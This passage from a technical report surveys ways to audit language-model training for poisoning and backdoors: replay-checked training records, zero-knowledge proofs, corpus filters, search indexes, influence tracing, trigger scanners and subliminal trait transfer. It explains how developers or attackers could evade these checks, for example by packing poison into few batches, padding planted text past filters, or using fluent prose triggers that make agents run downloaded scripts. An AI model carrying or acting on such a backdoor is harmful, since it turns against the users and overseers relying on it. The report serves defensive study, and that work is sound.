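where *H* is a hash function, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*n*</sub> are the documents, and *r* is a number that the developer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one document changes the seed and reshuffles the whole corpus. A forger who replaces a document would therefore have to match every recorded step with a new and essentially random batch. The same seed can fix the initial weights, which is necessary because a developer could otherwise start training from weights that already contain a backdoor.

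### Recording every step and replaying a few

Saving the weights after every step takes a lot of storage. A model with two billion parameters takes up 4 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a run of 100,000 steps would produce 400 TB of checkpoints. Training Witnesses, the system that Liu and Sharma presented in 2026, instead stores a short fingerprint of the weights at each step. A recording program runs alongside the training code on the developer's machines:

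1. Before training, it records hashes of the training code and the initial weights, together with a one-time number for the run. The auditor treats an abandoned run as a failure, so the developer can't keep restarting until the random checks miss the cheating.
2. Before each step, it records a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state. The optimiser state consists of values, such as running averages of earlier adjustments, that affect the next adjustment.
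3. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimiser state.
4. It computes a number between 0 and 1 from these records. If the number is below a threshold, such as 0.01, it selects the step for a replay check.
5. In a replay check, it runs the declared code on the saved inputs. It compares the resulting fingerprint and optimiser state with the recorded ones, and also compares one randomly chosen weight.
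6. It signs the record and links it to the previous one by including that record's hash. It uses each signing key only once.

The developer can't cheat only on unchecked steps, because the program decides whether to check a step after recording its results. The auditor checks the signatures, the selection of steps and the replay results, and confirms that each step starts from the weights the previous one ended with. The auditor then checks that the released model's fingerprint appears in the record. None of this requires repeating any training, and in Liu and Sharma's tests, a single processor core could do it while reading the record as a stream.

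The fingerprint is a hash of a sketch, a smaller set of numbers computed from the weights. The program computes the sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns. For example, if a row has the weights 5, 1 and 4, and the random matrix has a single column with the entries 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, the sketch of that row is (5 + 2 + 8)/3 = 5. Changing any one weight changes the sketch, but a cheater could keep it at 5 by changing two weights, for example by making the row 7, 0 and 4. In general, if the random matrix has *l* columns, a change that leaves the sketch of a row the same has to alter at least *l* + 1 weights in that row, which makes comparing a random weight more likely to find a difference.

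The record can also be used to check whether the developer trained on a particular passage. The program stores a hash of every stretch of a chosen number of tokens in each batch, so someone can hash the passage and look for a match. If there is none, and the rest of the record passes the auditor's checks, the developer probably didn't train on that exact passage. As with the hash searches described earlier, changing a few tokens can prevent a match.

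Liu and Sharma tested the system on models from 100 million to about 2 billion parameters. They replaced, added or removed training sequences while the program replayed 1% of steps. Detection rates closely matched the theoretical ones, and detection was nearly certain in the range they took from earlier poisoning research. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They measured these increases over 100 million tokens, far fewer than in a full pretraining run.

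The researchers also tried to alter a finished model with 100 million parameters so that it behaved differently on chosen text while its sketch stayed the same. The sketch detected every altered model they report.

### Trusting the program that keeps the record

The recording program runs on machines the developer controls, so its protection against tampering has to be built in. Liu and Sharma obfuscate part of the program, scrambling the code so that it is hard to understand or change. They assume that the developer can't imitate this part, extract its code or alter it without damaging the record. A developer who overcame the obfuscation could sign a false record of the whole run, including the results of the replay checks, so replaying more steps wouldn't help.

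The evidence for this assumption is thin. The researchers gave the program to an AI coding agent based on the Kimi K3 model and asked it to produce a false record that would pass verification. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. The researchers did not commission a professional security audit, and a developer with skilled engineers, several agents and months to prepare would be a harder test. A cryptographic proof that the recording program ran correctly could replace the obfuscation. The paper's formal security argument assumes such a proof, but the tested version uses obfuscation because it is faster.

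Independent parties can also replay the steps on their own hardware, as in OVIG, Su and colleagues' system for outsourced training after pretraining. A committee replays random intervals and compares the gradients, which are the calculated weight adjustments. It accepts differences no larger than those between honest runs on different processors. OVIG detected all the attacks in their tests and added 14.3% to the computation. It relies on most committee members being honest, and the training company has to disclose the data and weights needed for the replay. It can detect only cheating that changes the gradients by more than the accepted amount.

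### The arithmetic of replay checks

Let *p* be the share of steps that the program replays and *k* the number of steps in which the developer used undeclared data. Each of those steps escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If the selections are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Steps with undeclared data | 0.1% of steps replayed | 1% replayed | 10% replayed |
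|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 22% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 41% |

If a developer secretly plants 250 documents and each one lands in a different batch, replaying 1% of the training steps will probably expose them. This probability doesn't depend on the length of the run, because in a longer run the program replays more steps, but a smaller share of all steps are bad.

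The formula assumes that replaying a bad step always exposes it. Liu and Sharma prove a weaker guarantee against a cheater who finds weight changes that the sketch doesn't register. Suppose such a change affects 1,000 weights out of two billion and leaves the optimiser state unchanged. A replay compares only one random weight directly, so it has a one in two million chance of finding the change. Ordinary training on undeclared documents is much easier to detect because it usually changes a large share of the weights, and a random sketch is very unlikely to miss that.

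### Packing the poison into a few steps

A developer who wants to evade replay checks would put the undeclared documents into as few steps as possible. All 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment would fit into one 491,520-token batch, the size Choi and colleagues used. A replay check of 1% of steps would have only a 1% chance of catching that step.

One batch may not be enough to create a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues found that an attack needs more poisoned examples in total when they are packed densely into batches. But this gives limited protection against a dishonest developer, who can generate thousands of extra documents and add them directly. Souly and colleagues created a language-switching backdoor with four fully poisoned batches. Replaying 1% of all training steps would have a 3.9% chance of catching at least one of four such steps, and a 95% chance would require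 replaying 53%.

The auditor can make packing riskier by choosing some steps deliberately. Further training on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor, so a developer has a reason to plant it late. Replaying the last 1,000 steps in a run of 100,000 would take about as much compute as replaying a random 1% of steps, and would catch anyone who planted the documents there. The auditor could also replay steps in which the weights changed unusually far, but Choi and colleagues point out that a developer might hide a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than declared. Neither method guarantees that the auditor will find four bad steps in the middle of a long run.

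### What zero-knowledge proofs add

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one in which the developer proves that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing else about either. The auditor doesn't have to see the documents or the weights, or trust an obfuscated program. If the proof covers every training step, a single step with undeclared data makes it fail, so packing the poisoned data into a few steps no longer helps.

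To produce such a proof, the developer expresses each training step as a system of equations. Additions and multiplications fit easily, but neural networks also use other operations. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, handle it by having the developer commit to two extra values for each input *z*: its absolute value *a*, and a bit *b* that is 1 if *z* is positive and 0 if it is negative. The proof then has to show that

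*z* = *a*(2*b* − 1) and output = *ab*.

If *z* is −3, then *a* = 3 and *b* = 0. The first equation gives 3 × (−1) = −3, and the second gives the correct output, 0. Both equations use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Because the same equations recur in every layer and step, the developer can combine many of them into one proof.

With this method, Sun and colleagues could prove a training step in under a second for an image network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 images. Souly and colleagues' largest language model run used 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. If proving time grows in proportion to parameters times examples, with each token counted as one example, and the image network's step in *zkDL* takes one second, a proof for that run would take roughly 170,000 years. Using many processors would help, but not enough to make the method practical.

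Fine-tuning is easier because a developer can leave the original weights fixed and train only a small set of added ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving time per step for sequences of 2,048 tokens. The method combines the proofs for all steps into one file of 4 to 6 MB, which an auditor can check in less than 0.2 seconds. It also replaces some of the usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised the models' perplexity by 2% to 3%.

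*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a kind of proof that takes less computation, and the amount doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The proof shows that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that the auditor chooses. But a model trained on extra, poisoned data could reach the same score, so the proof doesn't show whether the model was trained on undeclared data.

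### A design for the largest models

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design for verifying the training of models the size of Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion parameters). They reduce the computation needed by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run. The design checks the rounded arithmetic that GPUs perform, while earlier systems proved a slightly different calculation with whole numbers. It also keeps the model's architecture secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) had noted that existing proofs of training reveal the training procedure.

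The developer first commits to the corpus, the initial weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, it publishes Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer at every step. Network taps controlled by the auditor record hashes of the data passing between machines. When the auditor selects a step, the developer repeats it and proves that randomly chosen entries agree with the committed data, the published roots and the recorded traffic. Checking 4,605 random entries from a result leaves a chance of about 10<sup>−20</sup> of missing an error that affects at least 1% of its entries.

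| System | What the developer proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One step of an image network with 10 million parameters | Under 1 second, measured |
| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning step that trains only added weights | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, measured |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Random samples from one step of a model with 405 billion parameters | About 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, estimated |

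At this scale, a proof for one step would cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume for the training itself. They suggest instead proving ten complete steps and many smaller pieces, for about $326,000. The other changes would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

The word "possible" in the paper's title refers to a design that nobody has built. The researchers estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. Several assumptions are especially important:

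- **Exact repetition.** A repeated step has to give the same result to the last bit. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs, this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. One common way of splitting larger models across GPUs still has no fast, exactly repeatable version.
- **Independent network records.** Without the taps, a developer could publish consistent roots for a calculation that never took place. The taps can't see traffic between GPUs inside one machine, and there is still no standard way to match the recorded traffic to the training calculations.
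- **Proofs of the backward pass.** This is the part of a step that calculates the weight adjustments. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model using the arithmetic of real GPUs. The researchers call this the riskiest part of the project, and failure could force them to redesign the system.
- **A limited kind of training.** The design covers pretraining in one data centre for models that use all their weights on every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

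Even if all of this worked, the proposed level of checking would suit large violations better than small ones. Suppose a developer trains on *α* times as much data as it declared. One random check of a training document finds undeclared data with probability 1 − 1/*α*, so *Q* checks find some with probability

1 − *α*<sup>−*Q*</sup>.

Two checks are enough for a 99% chance of detecting undeclared data if the developer used ten times the declared data, and 49 are enough if it used 10% more. By the same formula, detecting 250 extra documents in a mix the size of Olmo 3's (3.87 billion documents) would take about 71 million checks. If those documents were spread across 250 of 100,000 training steps, the ten complete proofs would have only a 2.5% chance of including one of those steps.

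Hardware records can also support checks that don't use zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes examining random samples of these records in facilities with no outside network connection.

### What passes every check

A developer could still add a backdoor after pretraining, so the auditor needs evidence for every stage up to the released model. Reinforcement learning is harder to cover because the model produces much of its training data during the run. The developer can't commit to that data in advance, so Choi and colleagues' method doesn't apply. Liu and Sharma's system can in principle record any training step with a fixed update rule, but they tested it only on pretraining.

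These methods all look for undeclared data, so none of them detects poison in the declared corpus. If the developer unknowingly commits to 250 planted documents, the model memorises them like any other recent text. Replaying the batches that contain them reproduces the recorded weights, and a zero-knowledge proof of the run verifies, because the developer trained exactly as it declared.

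## Searching a corpus for planted documents

An auditor has to examine the documents themselves to find planted text in the declared corpus. The simplest way is to read a random sample. If an attacker has planted 250 of ten billion documents, a sample of one million has only a 2.5% chance of containing at least one of them, by the sampling formula used earlier for pipeline checks. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 120 million, and the auditor still has to recognise the planted document.

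### False alarms and the cost of reading everything

Scanning every document removes luck from the search but produces false alarms. Suppose a classifier flags all 250 planted documents and 0.1% of the others. It then flags ten million documents that weren't planted, and only one in 40,000 flagged documents is planted.

The table estimates what it would take to read these documents. It assumes that a person needs one minute per document and works 2,000 hours a year, and that ten billion documents contain 9.3 trillion tokens, as in Dolma 3's pool. It also assumes prices of $0.10 per million tokens for a cheap language model and $2 for a strong one.

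| Documents | Human readers | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten billion | 83,000 working years | $930,000 | $19 million |
| Ten million flagged by a classifier | 83 working years | $930 | $19,000 |

People can't review even the flagged documents in a reasonable time, but a developer that spends $100 million on a training run could afford to have a language model read the whole corpus.

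It is less clear that the model would recognise planted text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on planted fine-tuning examples that resembled ordinary training data. Most set-ups found none of the planted examples. The best one missed more than half, with an F1 score of 0.378. This score combines recall, the share of planted examples that a method flags, with precision, the share of flagged examples that are planted. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that some planted data keeps its effect even after filtering by a judge that has a full description of the attack.

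False alarms matter less to a developer who only wants to remove planted text. Dolma 3's filters already discard most of the web, so deleting another 0.1% without review would do little harm. The developer mainly needs high recall. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 planted documents, so if *N* planted documents get past the other filters, a new filter has to catch at least 1 − 100/*N* of them. That is 60% for 250 documents, 96% for 2,500 and 99.6% for 25,000.

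### What automatic filters catch

Published detection rates can be misleading. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of filters for retrieval systems, in which a chatbot looks up documents before it answers. In at least eight, the planted documents had an obvious identifying feature, such as repeating the target question word for word. In another five, the planted documents could be identified by their length. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-alarm rate at the setting the filter would use in practice.

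The researchers then padded planted medical documents to normal length with meaningless shuffled words. One stage of a filter called TrustRAG had missed none of the unpadded documents but missed 82.7% of the padded ones. The researchers' own filter went from missing none to missing 98.6%, because the padding lowered most planted documents' scores below its fixed cut-off. It still scored a random planted document above a random clean one 95.3% of the time. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of clean documents, the filter missed 32.1% of the planted ones, but in a corpus of ten billion documents that cut-off would wrongly flag about 500 million.

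Quality and perplexity filters remove text that doesn't resemble normal writing. They should catch the documents from the 250-document experiment, which Anthropic described in a 2025 article as a piece of real text followed by the trigger and hundreds of random tokens. But *SilentRetrieval* (2026) found that perplexity filters and other lightweight checks were not enough to stop fluent planted text in retrieval systems. Dolma 3's filters removed most of the pages on which Graf and colleagues had simulated planted comments, but they removed nearly as many when the pages had their original comments, so the high removal rate is only weak evidence that the filters can detect poison.

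Fluent poison can also be more effective. Hu and colleagues planted their agent backdoor in two ways. One used imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could find by their format. The other used ordinary-looking prose, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated the rule connecting the trigger to the command. The prose version was far more effective, so a filter for chat formats would have missed the stronger attack.

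Clustering near-duplicates can catch an attacker who publishes the same document many times, but not one who posts the same short comment on different pages. Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents to their simulation, and it made no difference. If two 1,000-word pages have only a 38-word comment in common, fewer than 2% of their five-word fragments match. MinHash, with the settings described earlier, has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of identifying them as near-copies. Dolma 3's search for repeated passages starts at 500 bytes, about twice the length of such a comment. An auditor could lower this limit, but would then also find huge numbers of quotations and standard notices.

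An attacker can also avoid repetition altogether. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their 500,000 prose documents from 10,000 topics in 50 styles, which is enough for each document to have its own combination.

Still, planted documents have to share something, or the model would not learn a common behaviour from them. *TraceGuard* (2026) uses this idea to filter captioned images. It compares several rankings of the examples and looks for patterns that the suspicious ones share, without needing an estimate of how many are planted. It suppressed a variety of attacks across 19 set-ups and often kept more clean data than competing methods. However, it can remove examples from a clean dataset, and attackers who know the method may be able to evade it. It is the closest work to a filter for small amounts of poison, but no published method seems to reliably find a few hundred planted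 documents in a text pretraining corpus.

Counting rare strings can reveal a trigger that appears nowhere else on the web, but a large corpus contains many other rare strings. Under a common version of Zipf's law, a fraction 1/*n* of distinct words occurs at least *n* times, so a corpus with a billion distinct words, including names, typing errors and product codes, would have about three million that occur between 200 and 500 times. An attacker can also use a common string as the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic", and the backdoor worked about as well with paths absent from the planted documents (92.0%) as with paths present in them (92.2%). The attacker's web address did appear in the planted documents, but honest installation guides also include instructions to download and run scripts.

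Comparing crawls from different dates can identify text added to an old page. It can also catch a malicious Wikipedia edit made just before a snapshot, since the edit will usually be gone from the next one. The method doesn't work for new pages, and about 35% of the pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. On older pages, it flags honest new comments along with planted ones, so it only narrows the search. Graf and colleagues proposed this check but did not measure how much poison it would catch.

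Ranking documents by provenance also narrows the search. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging or down-weighting pages where anyone can post without an account. By their figures, these are about 0.8% of crawled pages. At that share, a corpus of ten billion documents would contain about 77 million of them. If all 250 planted documents are in this group, the auditor needs to sample only about 920,000 of its documents for a 95% chance of drawing at least one. This search would miss text from attackers who create accounts, publish their own websites or buy expired domains.

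### Rewriting the documents

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages to improve their quality, which also destroys some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters, then asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
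| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer to a question with a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful answer | Meaning of the answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | Meaning of the claim | 65.3% |

The language model removed most of the unusual strings but kept most of the meaning. Rewriting could therefore prevent a backdoor that depends on a strange trigger, since few triggers remain next to the behaviour they set off. It offers little protection against planted opinions, because an attacker who needs 250 claims to survive would have to plant only about 380. Graf and colleagues did not test prose that states a rule about an everyday trigger. Such a rule might survive well, since it is closer to a claim than to gibberish.

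### From a suspicious behaviour back to the documents

Searching is much easier when an auditor knows what to look for. Suppose an agent unexpectedly tries to download a script from an unfamiliar web address. The auditor can then find every document in the corpus that contains that address.

Reading trillions of words for each query would take too long, so full-text search uses an index. A suffix array is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are

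a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana.

Everything that starts with "an" is in one block, so a search finds the block quickly and its length shows that "an" occurs twice.

A suffix array can be about six times as large as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% of the text's size by storing only every 32nd entry and a compressed, rearranged copy of the text. They indexed 46 TB, including three Common Crawl releases, in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine. At the same rate, indexing Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take about 26 days and produce an index of about 10 TB. Counting a string of up to ten characters took at most 0.4 seconds, and counting a string of 1,000 characters took up to 25 seconds. The researchers estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines.

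*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's whole answer instead of a chosen phrase. It finds passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the long and unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. When a language model rated the relevance of the results from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

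Liu and colleagues stress that a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. Exact search also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

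Influence estimates try to measure cause directly. One such method, TracIn, uses the fact that training on a document *d* changes the weights by −*η*∇*L*(*d*), where *L* is the loss on that document and *η* the learning rate. If *B* measures the strength of a suspicious behaviour, the step changes *B* by about −*η*∇*L*(*d*) · ∇*B*. Adding this up over saved checkpoints *k* gives the score

score(*d*) = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *η*<sub>*k*</sub> ∇*L*<sub>*k*</sub>(*d*) · ∇*B*<sub>*k*</sub>.

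A high score suggests that the document strengthened the behaviour. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that worked on 80.9% of triggered prompts after fine-tuning. Of the highest-scoring 5% of examples, 94.7% were planted. Removing the top 10% reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 5% and hardly affected accuracy on clean inputs. These results depended on the choice of *B*. Average precision fell from 0.872 to 0.481 when *B* was the loss on the whole response instead of the model's raw score for the answer.

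This is hard to repeat in pretraining. Calculating ∇*L* for every document at a single checkpoint takes about as much computation as training on the whole corpus once, and Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. Removing the top 10% would mean deleting a billion documents. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the data. It is more practical to find a few thousand candidates with a text index and calculate influence only for those.

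Researchers have also developed poison traceback for classifiers. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two methods that start from one misclassified input. Poison Forensics repeatedly clusters the training examples and discards clusters until it has isolated the examples responsible for the misclassification, while GAS uses influence estimates. According to the paper, both methods worked less well on unbalanced training data.

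Developers can prepare a model for tracing while they train it. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each fine-tuning dataset a tag and trained models to add the right tag to an answer when a secret debug word comes before the question. With five datasets, two models of about 8 billion parameters gave the right tag about 96% of the time. A separate classifier that read the answers was right about 98% of the time. When the answers were single letters, text-matching methods failed but DebugLM still worked. It could also distinguish 199 fictional authors within one dataset.

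Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle millions of sources, and a single Common Crawl release covers 34.2 million domains. Even a perfect tag would identify only the website, not the person who posted a comment there.

Anthropic reported a case of such tracing in its 2025 system card for Claude 4. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to a fictional company called Jones Foods, as if the company had been involved in its training. Anthropic recognised the name from its own published experiments. About 150,000 transcripts of those experiments had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. They affected the model much as poisoned data would, though nobody had planted them to do harm. Additional training largely removed the behaviour. Anthropic began adding a marker string to the transcripts it publishes so that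 developers can exclude them from future corpora.

### What a kept corpus makes possible later

In its 2025 article, Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the planted text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Once the text is in a committed corpus, the attacker can't change it, but the defender can search the same documents again with each new detection method.

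This advantage depends on the developer keeping the corpus. Websites delete comments and domains disappear, so a developer who discards the text may not be able to reconstruct it from the web. The commitment lets outsiders confirm that the stored copy is still complete.

An auditor who traces an agent's command to 250 documents can use the data records to find which other models the developer trained on the same corpus. Other developers can search their own corpora for the attacker's address, since many of them use Common Crawl. Provenance records may show that the documents came from a few websites or appeared in the same month, which could help the auditor find planted text that doesn't contain the address.

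The developer can then retrain without the documents, which is the most reliable remedy but can take weeks on expensive hardware. Fine-tuning against the known behaviour is cheaper. It almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests, but some traces can remain, as in the Claude case.

### When nobody knows the trigger

If nobody has seen the planted behaviour, there is nothing to search for, but auditors can try to extract the trigger from the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner that does this. The scanner lets the model generate text freely, which may reproduce planted examples the model has memorised. It then looks for recurring strings and tests which of them cause unusual outputs and internal activity.

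According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, an output that varies from case to case.

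The scanner works less well when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Poison planted in pretraining data could be even harder to extract this way. If a model produced planted text in proportion to its share of the corpus, 250 planted documents among ten billion would yield one such sample in 40 million.

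Keeping the corpus makes an uncertain scan more useful, because the auditor can look up each candidate string and read the documents that contain it. A string that appears in 250 unrelated comments, always followed by the same advice, deserves attention even if the scanner ranked it low.

The other option is to catch the behaviour when it happens. Hu and colleagues consider monitoring an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data, because the agent has to issue the planted command whatever the trigger is. They recommend isolating agents from important systems, limiting their permissions and requiring human approval for risky commands. If the developer also logs blocked commands, a single failed attack can provide the string needed to search the corpus. An attacker who uses the backdoor only once, against an unmonitored agent, may leave no such string.

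## Harmful effects that reading the documents does not reveal

A model could still behave badly even if its corpus matches the commitment, a proof covers every training step, and an auditor has read every document and found nothing harmful. The auditor judges a document by its content, but training uses the document only to adjust the model's weights, and the adjustment can change behaviour on subjects that the document never mentions. Hu and colleagues planted their agent backdoor in ordinary prose that stated which trigger should lead to which command, but training can also produce behaviour that no document describes.

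### A response missing from the training data

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although no training document contained the two together. They developed the method for dataset owners who want to detect unauthorised use. The owner adds specially made passages to a dataset before publishing it, and later tries the secret prompt on a suspected model. Training on these passages adjusts the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the prompt and response together would, so the model learns the pairing without seeing it.

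The prompt consisted of 256 random tokens and the response of one to ten. The researchers trained models on 5 to 10 billion tokens, and the passages made up 0.003% of this text. They counted a response token as learned if the model ranked it among its 20 most likely next tokens, out of a vocabulary of 49,136. This would happen by chance about 0.04% of the time. With five-token responses, the model with 135 million parameters learned 20% of the response tokens, the one with 360 million learned 80%, and the one with 1.4 billion learned 100%. Fine-tuning on a billion clean tokens did not change these figures.

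The amount of poison seemed to matter more than its share of the training data, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy on one secret stayed at 25% when the researchers doubled the training data without adding poison, and fell to 20% when they quadrupled it.

An auditor would notice these passages, because they are gibberish. A standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality, and the example printed in the paper repeats short pieces of the secret response. But nobody could tell from reading them which prompt they affect. The experiment is far from a practical attack, because the response was random and harmless, and a token can be among the 20 most likely without the model ever writing it. Bouaziz and colleagues leave designing less conspicuous passages to future work.

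If an auditor saw a model give such a response, searching the corpus for its full text would find nothing. Influence estimates should work better, because the researchers optimised the passages so that training on them would adjust the model's weights to favour the secret. After finding one such passage, the auditor could use provenance records to find others by the same publisher.

### Traits that pass through model-written text

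In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote on an unrelated subject. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model (the teacher) to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They trained a second copy of the same model (the student) on the teacher's numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

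Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. A simplified calculation gives the idea. Suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to the shared weights. On any set of texts, this changes the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student learns to match those outputs by reducing the squared difference, its first step is proportional to *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is then proportional to

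Δ · (*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the trait whenever the trait affects the outputs at all, whatever the texts are about. This result does not follow for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a backdoor can spread in this way. They fine-tuned teachers to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name, then had them write number sequences. After training on about 90,000 sequences, students answered 23.5% of prompts with female names in French, and 0.0% of the others. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, and a text corpus doesn't contain such probabilities. A student trained on the numbers alone, with 4.5 million sequences, answered up to 17.0% of prompts with female names in French, but this rate later fell to 8.5%.

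Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small added set. It also weakened when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed it when they fine-tuned all the weights, and also between models with different starting weights. They compared students of biased teachers with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The last column below gives the typical rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal.

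| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is usually much stronger with one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that part of the signal depends on how a particular model represents the trait. The models in the table are small, at 160 million and 1 billion parameters. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training that had damaged their general language ability.

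Ordinary answers can carry a trait between model families more strongly than numbers do. For *Phantom Transfer*, researchers told Gemma 3 to favour a subject such as Ronald Reagan while it answered general instructions briefly, and removed every answer that hinted at the subject. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the remaining answers and asked it to name its favourites. When they first removed a random tenth of those answers, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of tests. A language-model judge that knew the method and the target flagged only 2.3% of the answers. The rate was still 64% when the researchers removed the flagged answers, and 60% when they had another model paraphrase every answer.

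In these experiments, unlike Souly and colleagues', the share of poisoned text mattered more than the amount. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one twice the size with the same 40% share of poisoned answers. This is reassuring for web text, where any one biased model is likely to have written only a small part. The risk is greater when one model writes much of the data for a training stage. Cloud and colleagues' condition is that the two models share starting weights. The models that helped write Olmo 3's synthetic text don't share its starting weights, but a developer meets the condition by fine-tuning a model on text from another model built from the same weights. All of these experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't show how much transfer to expect in pretraining.

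An auditor may be able to find a hidden trait without reading for it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the instruction that best explains a dataset. If a model wrote the data under instruction *s*\*, its average loss on that data under another instruction *s* is

*L*(*s*) = *H* + *D*(*s*\*, *s*).

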